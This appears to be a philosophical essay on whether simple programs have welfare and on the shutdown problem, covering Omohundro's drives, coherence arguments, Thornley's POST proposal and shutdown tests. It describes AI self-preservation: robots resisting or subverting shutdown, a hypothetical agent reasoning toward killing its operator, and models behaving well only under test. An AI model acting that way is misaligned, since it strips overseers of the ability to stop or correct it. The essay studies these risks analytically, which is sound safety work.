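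In *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, Veit argues against Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini that welfare requires sentience. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hold that an individual is a welfare subject if and only if it can possess at least one thing that contributes to welfare, such as knowledge or a satisfied desire. A person's welfare can improve while she is unconscious, for example if one of her desires comes true while she sleeps. They argue that if welfare can change without any change in experience, it is unclear why welfare should require experience. Veit replies that knowledge and satisfied desires count only when they belong to a conscious subject. Health may be good for a person, and a plant can be more or less healthy, but he doesn't think this gives the plant any welfare.

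Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also imagine a being physically identical to a human but without experiences. They then give it a constant, mild feeling of pleasure unconnected to anything it does, and find it hard to believe that its satisfied desires would suddenly begin to matter. Veit agrees that the desires wouldn't matter, because nothing links them to the pleasure, but he accepts that the being would now be a welfare subject. If engineers could add the same constant pleasure to always-block, then on Veit's view deleting the program would end something good. That would be true whatever the program's output, so the case for sparing always-wait would be just as strong if it had the same pleasure.

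### Interests that come from function

A thing might have interests without desires or feelings. John Basl, in *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*, distinguishes psychological interests from what he calls teleo interests, which a thing has because its parts work towards some end. A maple tree's leaves have the end of helping it grow, because natural selection favoured earlier trees whose leaves did so. Pouring acid on the tree is therefore bad for it, although it feels nothing. A machine's parts have ends because somebody designed them for a purpose, so Basl concludes that if trees have teleo interests, machines do too.

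Basl rejects the objection that a machine's ends belong to the people who made it. Farmers grow corn for their own use, he argues, but a drought would still be bad for the corn in a field they had abandoned. Similarly, a parent's hopes may help explain why a daughter chose her career, but a promotion still benefits the daughter. In *The good of non-sentient entities*, Basl and Sandler reach the same conclusion by considering synthetic organisms, which are both living things and artefacts. They find no reason to deny that these organisms have a good of their own, and accept that ordinary artefacts must then have one too.

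On this view, whether always-block has a teleo interest depends on why the programmer wrote it. If she wrote it to keep the machine running, deleting it frustrates a teleo interest. If she chose the word "block" by tossing a coin, the program has no such interest, although the code is identical. If she wrote always-wait so that an operator could always turn the machine off, turning it off fulfils the program's purpose and leaving the switch alone does not benefit it, so two equally mindless programs can have opposite teleo interests.

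Basl doesn't think this should change how people treat machines. He considers it permissible for people who want no children to be sterilised, even though this defeats a function of their organs, because psychological interests take priority. He also imagines biologists who grow a million trees and then destroy them to learn about the origins of plant life. He thinks this is permissible if nobody else suffers as a result, and that people may likewise recycle their computers "with impunity".

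Basl goes further in his later book, *The Death of the Ethic of Life*. According to Dunnington's review, he argues that even corkscrews have a welfare, but that having a welfare doesn't give something direct moral status. People who think all living things matter morally because they can flourish or fail would then have to either deny that plants have a welfare or give moral status to corkscrews. By contrast, *A Framework for Grounding the Moral Status of Intelligent Machines* treats having a good of one's own as enough for some moral status, though less than sentience confers.

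| View | What always-block would need | Verdict on deleting it |
|---|---|---|
| Desire satisfaction | A desire to keep running | No harm, unless one credits it with that desire |
| Complex agency without consciousness | Complex goals or robust agency | No harm |
| Sentientism | Experiences that feel good or bad | No harm |
| Function | A maker who wrote it to keep the machine on | Frustrates an interest, which Basl thinks people may disregard |
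| Tomasik's gradualism | Some faint resemblance to a mind | At most a nearly infinitesimal harm |

### A billion copies

A tiny harm can become a large one if it happens often enough. Suppose that deleting one copy of always-block is a billionth as bad as killing a mouse. A short loop that starts a thousand copies a second could start a billion in under twelve days. If the harms add up, deleting them all would be as bad as killing the mouse. Then, however small the harm of deleting one copy, deleting enough copies would outweigh any given human interest. Someone could make it seriously wrong to turn off a computer by leaving such a loop running on it for long enough.

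One way to avoid this is to say that very small harms don't add up. Many people feel that no number of pinpricks is as bad as torture. Tomasik is unsure about this, because a single jab from one pin seems less bad than thousands of jabs from a slightly shorter pin. Repeating this comparison with longer and longer pins leads to the conclusion that some enormous number of pinpricks is worse than being stabbed with a sword.

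He argues that even if such a threshold exists, it need not exclude simple programs. He distinguishes how badly something suffers by its own standards (S) from the moral weight it has because of its complexity (w). Suppose each copy has S = 90 and w = 10⁻⁹, and only suffering above a threshold of 10 counts.

- Tomasik compares S with the threshold before applying the weight. Since 90 is above 10, every copy counts, and the total is 10⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 90 = 90.
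- If one applies the weight first, each copy's suffering is 0.00000009, which is below 10, so the total is 0.

Tomasik justifies his method by arguing that a game character would give up almost anything to avoid being shot if it could make such trades. This may be reasonable for a character that protects its health and weighs one move against another. Always-block has no standards of its own from which to derive a value of 90, and nothing in its code indicates what it would give up. Under his method, the problem therefore remains for more complicated programs, but there is no number for this one.

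Basl's tree example suggests a different reply, that some kinds of interest always take priority over others. The example supports this only partly, because someone who agrees that a million trees are not enough to stop the experiment might still think that a trillion would be.

It is also unclear how many systems would have a moral claim. A billion processes could each return "block" once, or one process could run the same two lines a billion times. The outputs would be the same, so it seems arbitrary to give the billion processes a billion times the moral importance of the one. *From cacophony to hierarchy* notes that the ethical stakes depend on how many subjects a system contains. A reader commenting on *The stakes of AI moral status* raises a practical version of the problem, asking how to allocate votes to copies of an AI. Counting all identical copies as one would stop their moral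 importance from growing with their number, but it would be an odd rule for beings that could suffer, since two identical animals in pain are surely worse than one.

A large number of wants can also count in favour of the loop. If each copy wants to run and does run, the loop creates a billion satisfied wants. Anyone who thinks it good to create satisfied wants would then have a reason to leave such loops running on every spare computer. The copies might equally want to be off, since, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, behaviour fits opposite preferences. If p is the probability that a copy wants to run, and the two possible wants are equally strong, the expected harm of deleting N copies is:

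N × w × (2p − 1)

When p is 1/2, this is zero for any number of copies. When p is 0.51, it is 2% of N × w, and fifty billion copies are enough to equal one mouse. Ignorance about what the programs want therefore removes the problem only if the two possibilities balance exactly. Basl gives a related argument that doesn't need an exact balance: if current machines have psychological interests, people can't find out what those interests are, and people are excused for failing to meet obligations they couldn't have discovered.

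The same arithmetic applies to probabilities for someone who is nearly sure that always-block has no moral weight. Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, says that even people who think consciousness is all or nothing should give some probability to its being present in programs that learn from rewards. Suppose there is one chance in a billion that a copy of always-block matters as much as a mouse. The expected harm of deleting a billion copies is again that of killing one mouse. But the copies are identical, so presumably either all of them matter or none does. Deleting them would almost certainly do no harm, with a one-in-a-billion chance of being as bad as killing a billion mice. People disagree about whether such small probabilities should guide decisions. If they should, the same reasoning applies to grains of sand, so it gives no special reason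 to worry about programs.

The simplest reply is that a billion copies of always-block have no moral claim because each copy has none. Anyone who thinks that always-block has no wants or feelings, and that function alone creates no moral claim, can give this reply. It doesn't extend to a billion copies of a program that learns, plans or represents its own condition, and the gradualist's case is stronger there.

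### Sympathy for scripted machines

Tomasik thinks people can partly choose how far to extend their sympathy. It is therefore worth knowing what their sympathy responds to. In an experiment by Horstmann and colleagues, a robot's plea made people more likely to leave it on. The researchers also varied the conversation before the plea. Half of the robot's conversations were social, with jokes and remarks about its birthday, and half were functional, with replies such as "Your answer has been recorded."

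The table gives the average time people hesitated before trying to switch the robot off. The breakdown of how many left it on comes from The Register's *Uptight robots that suddenly beg to stay alive* (2018) and the study's totals.

| Conversation | Robot's response | Left it on | Average hesitation of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social | Objects | About 5 of 21 | 6.2 seconds |
| Social | Silent | None | 5.1 seconds |
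| Functional | Objects | About 8 of 22 | 14.4 seconds |
| Functional | Silent | 1 | 4.3 seconds |

People hesitated longest before switching off a functional robot that objected, although Horstmann and colleagues had expected the most reluctance when a sociable robot did. The style of conversation had no significant effect on whether people left the robot on. Hesitation times in the group with the objecting functional robot varied widely, with a standard deviation of 15.4 seconds. The researchers suggest that an emotional plea from a businesslike robot contradicted people's impression of it, and that they needed time to make sense of this. People who were keen on technology hesitated longer when the robot objected, perhaps because they were curious about what it would do next. A long pause is therefore weak evidence that someone thought the robot had a will.

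The reasons people gave are better evidence. Of the 14 who left the robot on, eight said they felt sorry for it and six said they did not want to act against its will. Others said they had a free choice, wanted to see whether the robot would continue, or were afraid of doing something wrong. Some gave more than one reason. So at least a few of them treated a scripted sentence as expressing a wish.

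A difference in what the robot wanted can't explain their sympathy, because everyone met the same model of robot with scripted speech. If it had wanted to stay on, it would presumably have wanted this when it was silent too, and almost everyone tried to switch off the silent robot. People's reactions could therefore mislead them into sparing always-plead because of its sentence, or into switching off a machine that had something to lose but couldn't say so.

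Sympathy also changes with the situation. Horstmann and colleagues report that in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, Hoek and colleagues, 2007), people who had played a cooperative game with a robot took three times as long to switch it off if it had made intelligent and agreeable suggestions. In another experiment they describe, people told to give a robot increasingly strong electric shocks all went up to the maximum, although they showed compassion for it. In a third, everyone obeyed when told to destroy a small robot with a hammer, and most giggled or laughed while doing it.

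Instructions may have affected the switch-off experiment as well. The experimenter told people over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. They later rated this 2.9 on average, on a scale from 1 (a request) to 5 (a free choice). Some people may have felt sorry for a robot that objected but switched it off because they thought the experimenter wanted them to. The students, mostly on technical courses, probably also knew that someone was observing them, so people at home might behave differently.

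## What attribution means for the safety of simple policies

An operator can't switch off always-block, even if he is certain that it has no wants and no moral claim on him. People who expect machines to resist shutdown usually argue from what the machines will want. That argument doesn't apply to always-block, which prevents shutdown anyway.

### From a goal to a reason to stay on

Omohundro (2008) warns in *The Basic AI Drives* that a chess-playing robot will resist shutdown unless its designers take special precautions, even if nobody programs it to resist. He describes such drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *The Veto Variable*). Omohundro (2016) simplifies the argument in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*: a robot whose goal is to play good chess can't play once it is off, so it should try to stay on. Spelled out, the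 argument has five premises.

1. The robot has a goal that concerns outcomes. It ranks futures by how much good chess it plays in them.
2. Shutdown makes those outcomes worse, because a robot that is off plays no chess.
3. The robot can foresee that somebody may switch it off.
4. It has alternatives, and at least one of them makes shutdown less likely without costing more chess than it saves.
5. It picks whichever alternative it expects to serve the goal best.

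The robot therefore resists, although survival isn't part of its goal. Suppose it has ten steps in the switch world and can either play a game or block at each step. If the operator switches it off, it loses the game in progress. A robot that always plays finishes about one game on average, and one that blocks whenever the operator reaches for the switch finishes five. If it could safely destroy the switch in the first two steps, it would finish eight. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) extends this reasoning to a robot that expects the roboticist to keep trying to switch it off. Such a robot has a reason to stop him permanently, and a simple chess goal gives it no reason not to murder him.

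The second premise fails for some goals. For example, the author whose manuscript is ready to post no longer needs to survive to get it published. The fourth premise fails if the machine can't affect the switch. In that case, as Clark points out, the machine has reason to regret shutdown but no incentive to act.

It is also disputed how many goals favour survival. Clark cites a 2021 proof by Turner and colleagues that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it best to keep a range of options open. Suppose that a program that stays on can end up in any of three rooms, while turning it off leads to only one outcome. If each of these four outcomes gets a random score, the best one is a room three times out of four. But this result depends on how one divides up the outcomes. If "off" also covers three outcomes, because the operator might then go home, have lunch or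 read a book, staying on leads to the best outcome only half the time.

Clark reports that Gallow, using decision theory, finds no bias towards self-preservation in agents with randomly selected desires. Gallow concludes that we should not consider such an agent more likely than not to promote its own survival. Clark replies that his argument doesn't depend on random goals, because shutting down early reduces what an agent achieves for any goal that takes time. He concedes that this shows the direction of the incentive but not its strength.

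Always-block lacks three things that the argument requires.

| The argument requires | Chess robot | Always-block |
|---|---|---|
| A goal over outcomes | Ranks futures by the chess in them | Ranks nothing |
| Foresight | Predicts that the operator may switch it off | Receives a report of what he is doing but doesn't use it |
| Alternatives to compare | Compares playing, blocking and wrecking the switch | Returns "block" without considering "wait" |

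Some fixed-action programs come closer. The program that calculates its chance of still running compares its two outputs by their predicted results. But it scores running directly, as the survival agent does, so it doesn't derive a reason to survive from some other goal. Always-block resists only because of its code and wiring, and Omohundro's argument gives no grounds for expecting it to resist.

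### Whether coherence supplies the goal

Omohundro's argument assumes that a system has a goal, and some writers on AI safety have tried to derive this assumption from intelligence. They use coherence arguments, which show that an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose things it values, as a person with circular preferences would lose money to a trader. They conclude that an agent that avoids all such losses must maximise expected utility. A highly intelligent machine would presumably avoid them, so it would be a maximiser, and competent maximisers seem dangerous.

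The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that this doesn't show that the machine has a goal in any worrying sense. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) reconstructs his reasoning. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, as the twitching robot showed, so learning that a machine maximises expected utility doesn't rule out any behaviour and can't show that the machine is goal-directed. Extending the word "goal-directed" to cover twitching wouldn't show that the machine is dangerous, because not all behaviour is dangerous. In the switch world, always-wait and always-block both count as maximisers, but the operator can switch off only the always-wait machine.

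Shah concluded that an argument for danger needs the separate premise that the machine cares about outcomes. He thinks people may well build such machines, but that is a prediction about people, which no theorem about rational choice establishes. *There are no coherence theorems* questions an earlier step, the claim that a theorem shows incoherent agents can lose money in a series of trades. It argues that this claim depends on substantive assumptions that might be false. It also notes that writers on AI safety conclude from such arguments that advanced machines *will* be coherent, while people in other fields usually conclude that agents *ought* to be.

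In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Fernandez accepts Shah's logic but thinks it misses a connection. Anyone can describe a bottle cap as a maximiser, but the description is useless. A chess program is usually easier to predict by asking what one would do to win than by working through its source code on paper. Fernandez proposes that a system is goal-directed if treating it as a maximiser is the best way to predict it. A Python program can predict the twitching robot by printing "twitch" over and over. A program that modelled the whole world and every other way the robot might have twitched would be longer and no more accurate.

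This account resembles Dennett's and excludes always-block for the same reason, but Fernandez draws a conclusion about safety from it. If the best way to predict a system is to imagine having its goal, we should expect the system to seek whatever would help it achieve that goal, including staying on.

Shah replied that this proves too much, because many people have no better model of their laptop than that it is pursuing some goal, and they needn't worry that it will take over the world. Another commenter defended the definition by comparing laptops with mice. This commenter argued that a good definition should count a mouse as an agent without implying that mice are dangerous, and that a system becomes more dangerous as the best model of it describes a more powerful optimiser. A further comment raised the practical problem that an engineer has to work out how a proposed design will behave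 before she can tell whether it is best modelled as a maximiser, and by then she can probably tell directly whether it will turn against people.

Grace's own objection to Shah is that he argues about what coherence logically implies, when what matters is what it makes likely. She also points out that a system can look coherent from outside without being coherent. She imagines two cars parked in driveways with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit there. The other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The second car will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument. A machine with conflicting preferences could likewise change its behaviour as it resolved them, even if an observer had found a utility function that fitted its earlier behaviour.

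Grace's more realistic example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for what cost $5 before. If the assistant really prefers saving money to wasting it, it has a reason to correct the way it makes these comparisons. Grace expects such corrections to make machines less wasteful and so more effective at pursuing whatever they already pursued. She doesn't know how strong this pressure is, and notes that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

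AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), also by Grace, lists the conditions for this pressure to have any effect. The machine must be able to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough for it to matter, be motivated by the loss, and be able to alter its own preferences. Neither always-block nor the program that always picks the first option on a menu meets any of these conditions, although a trader can repeatedly take money from the menu program. The pressure falls instead on that program's owner, who is losing the money and can rewrite the program. Grace also notes that a machine's makers and competitors can push it towards coherence.

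Shah replied that he and Grace were mostly discussing different steps. Coherence might turn a machine that weakly pursues a goal into one that pursues it consistently, but his argument was about the earlier step, from being intelligent to having any goal at all. Grace agreed that the pressure toward coherence probably disappears in systems with no goal. If so, there is no reason to fear that a fixed-action program will develop a goal by becoming more consistent, and its output is already as consistent as it can be.

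### Danger without desire

Always-block is dangerous because its output prevents the operator from stopping the machine, and that danger doesn't depend on whether the program wants anything. Suppose a payroll machine has a fault that overpays the staff by $1,000 at every step. If the machine ran always-wait, the operator would stop it at the second step on average, and the fault would cost about $2,000. If it ran always-block, the fault would cost $1 million by the thousandth step.

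Clark argues that a machine needs neither sentience nor malice to be dangerous, only a goal and enough competence to recognize threats to it. A program needs even less to jam one particular switch. A warped door can trap someone in a burning house, and an investigator would look for what made it stick without asking what it was trying to do.

Whether a system has a goal matters much more when the operator tries a different approach. The table compares always-block with a capable robot that plans toward a goal.

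| What the operator does next | Always-block | Planning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pulls the plug out of the wall | Stops | May have arranged another power supply |
| Fits a second switch that "block" doesn't jam | Stops when he uses it | May look for a way to disable that switch too |
| Announces that he will switch it off tomorrow | Returns "block" as before | May act tonight |
| Convinces it that someone else will finish its task | Returns "block" as before | May lose its reason to resist |

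An operator who believes that always-block, which returns the same action every time, wants to survive will prepare for tricks it can't perform. He might search the network for hidden copies when he could just shut the program down. The opposite mistake, treating a planning robot as a fixed-action program, is worse because he may announce each countermeasure in front of the robot and give it time to respond.

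A desire can also be harmless if the program that has it can't act on it. Even if always-plead dreaded shutdown, the operator in the switch world could turn it off just as easily.

### What survivors look like

A population of machines can look as if it wants to survive even if no machine in it has a goal. Suppose engineers start 1,000 copies of always-wait and 1,000 of always-block, each on its own machine with its own operator. The table shows how many copies are still running on average.

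| Steps | Always-wait | Always-block | Share of survivors that block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 | 500 | 1,000 | 67% |
| 2 | 250 | 1,000 | 80% |
| 5 | 31 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 10 | 1 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

After ten steps, there is about a 38% chance that no copy of always-wait is left. About a thousand machines remain, and nearly all of them jam the switch whenever anyone reaches for it. No program has changed since the start. Jamming is so common because the operators could remove only the programs that let them. An inspector who arrived at this point without knowing that history might conclude that the machines want to survive, or that they learned to resist.

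Blockers can be rare at first. Suppose a thousand programmers correctly type "wait" and one types "block" by mistake. After ten steps, about one waiter is left on average, alongside the blocker. After twenty steps, the odds are about a thousand to one that the blocker is the only program still running.

Operators who sympathize with robots' pleas would produce a similar effect. If people behaved as they did in the experiment with the small humanoid robot, they would leave on about 302 of a thousand robots scripted to object to being switched off, and about 24 of a thousand silent ones. About 93% of those left on would be robots that had objected.

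The inspector can avoid this mistake by finding out how many machines there were at the start and what happened to the others. She can also rewire one of the survivors and see whether it adapts. Selection can produce machines with goals too, since a program that planned its survival would also still be running, so she can't tell from survival alone whether a machine has goals.

### What a constant output guarantees

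The main advantage of a fixed-action program is that an engineer can check every output in advance, because there is only one. Other programs are harder to test. One that reads 100-character messages made up of lower-case letters and spaces could receive about 10¹⁴³ different messages, too many for her to try. She can read always-block's code and know what it will return for every one of them.

The same check covers the program's future. It doesn't learn, so its millionth output will be the same as its first. It also can't behave well during a test and badly afterwards, which is a serious worry with systems that can detect when they're being tested. This holds only as long as the machine keeps running the code the engineer read, so she has to make sure separately that nobody replaces the file and restarts the program.

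The operator also has to check the effects of the output, which depend on everything around the program. A controller that always returns "open" is harmless while the pipe is empty but floods the building when the pipe is full. Always-wait looks obedient, but it would be impossible to switch off if the effects of the two outputs were swapped, and the operator could not detect that change by reading the code.

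The guarantee also doesn't carry over when someone combines fixed-action programs. Suppose a third program runs always-block when the operator reaches and always-wait when his hand is away. Each part returns a constant output, but the combination's output depends on what the operator does, so it resists only when he reaches. An engineer could reproduce any policy that picks from a finite list of actions by combining one constant program per action with a selector, and she would then have to check the selector.

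This predictability makes a program less useful. A program that always moves the king's pawn forward two squares makes a good first move as White, but its second move is illegal. Even when a fixed action is always legal, it suits only tasks in which the same action is always right. If a job involves ten yes-or-no decisions, each equally likely to go either way, a program that always answers "yes" gets all ten right about once in a thousand jobs.

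*Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* argues that longer tasks make the problem worse. Unexpected obstacles keep arising in a large and surprising world, so a system that still reaches a distant target probably keeps adjusting its actions to get there. The post uses "wanting" for this observable behaviour and makes no claim about what the system feels. Always-block returns the same action whatever happens, so it doesn't want anything in this sense. If the post is right, people who need difficult work done will have to build systems that do, and Omohundro's argument applies to those systems.

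Constant programs are still useful when one action is acceptable whatever happens. A factory robot might fall back on "stop moving" if its main program crashes, and an engineer would be glad that no input could make it do anything else. But she would first have to check that stopping is safe, even when the robot is holding something heavy over someone's head.

### A proposal that defines preference by choice

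The shutdown problem is how to build useful machines that still let people switch them off. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes to solve it by training agents to lack certain preferences. Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X when offered the two, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. He uses the word as shorthand for behaviour because behaviour is what matters for keeping agents under control, and he doesn't claim that preference in the ordinary sense is no more than this.

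On this definition, as on the economists' choice-based theory, always-block and always-wait each prefer the output they return. A program that tosses a coin has no preference. Thornley counts always-block as having a preference because its output never varies, and people who deny that it has preferences often do so for the same reason.

His main condition concerns trajectories. A trajectory is roughly a possible life of an agent, made up of its situations and actions, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. The agent should have preferences between many trajectories of the same length, so that it is useful, but none between trajectories of different lengths. He calls this POST, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories".

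Thornley illustrates a lack of preference with ice cream. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. No set of scores fits these choices, because pistachio would need the same score as two flavours whose scores differ. A POST-agent treats short and long lives this way, and no improvement to either makes it prefer one to the other.

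To show how this could keep an agent from resisting shutdown, he imagines one that cares only about paperclips. It can either allow shutdown or resist it, using effort that could have made one more paperclip.

| Choice | Paperclips in a short life | Paperclips in a long life | Chance of a long life | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average number of paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares short lives only with short lives and long lives only with long ones. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip in both comparisons, so it always allows shutdown. He proves that agents with POST-like preferences behave this way if they also won't give anything up to make one outcome more likely when they have no preference between the outcomes. He expects any competent agent to meet this condition.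 For example, someone who doesn't mind which flavour of free ice cream she gets won't bribe the seller to make one flavour more likely.

The three running programs show that obedience and POST have little to do with each other in simple cases. If the operator reaches for the switch at the last step, blocking certainly leads to a longer life than waiting. Always-block always chooses the longer life and always-wait always chooses the shorter one, so both violate POST, even though always-wait never resists. A coin-tossing program resists half the time, yet it has no preference between the two lives, as POST requires. It still isn't a POST-agent, because it also has no preferences between lives of the same length. Always-plead has only one output, so it has no choice for the definition to apply to.

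Thornley anticipates the worry that his agents would resist at random. He replies that a competent agent is never completely certain how long it will last, whatever it does. Every length of life then has some chance under both options, and the agent can compare them length by length, as in the paperclip example. This doesn't fully settle the switch world, even for an agent with such doubts, because his proof covers cases in which resisting leaves the agent with less of something it values, and blocking takes nothing from it. An engineer could bring the switch world under the proof by making each "block" use up a little of whatever the agent values.

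Clark accepts that his argument does not cover agents of this kind, since it assumes that an agent can rank all outcomes on a single scale. Thornley reports that a training method for POST has worked well on simple reinforcement learning agents. The method gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length, and prevents it from remembering which lengths it chose before. This result is encouraging, but it is much weaker evidence about systems that can read and plan.

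### Frozen networks and shutdown tests

A network whose weights no longer change can be harder to predict than a program that returns a fixed action. The fixed weights determine the rule that turns inputs into outputs, but the output can still differ for each input. An engineer can print out all the weights of a language model and still not know what it will do when someone tells it that it will soon be shut down.

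Researchers therefore put models in situations where shutdown is imminent and vary what the models are told. *AI Shows Evidence Of Self-Preservation Behavior* (Clarke, 2025) reproduces a summary of a news article about such controlled experiments. According to the summary, several advanced models sometimes resisted or subverted shutdown commands, even when explicitly instructed to allow shutdown. This third-hand account can't establish how often the models resisted or which wording made the difference. But the behaviour it describes differs from that of any fixed-action program, which would resist either every time, like always-block, or never, like always-wait.

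Such a result shows that a model can be dangerous in the same way as always-block, by preventing people from stopping it, but not that the model wants to survive. The model may have been trying to finish a task, as Omohundro's argument predicts. It may have misread the instructions, or its training may have rewarded it for getting past obstacles of any kind. Guaranteeing that someone else would finish the task, as in the behavioural test of intention, could help separate these explanations, but the model might not believe the guarantee.

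Passing a shutdown test also gives less assurance than it seems to. Suppose a model resists shutdown in one of every thousand situations. It will pass a hundred randomly chosen tests in a row about 90% of the time, and then resist about a thousand times in its first million uses. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand, researchers would need about 3,000 tests without a failure. Even that result would apply only to situations like the ones they tested, and users can type things the tests didn't cover.
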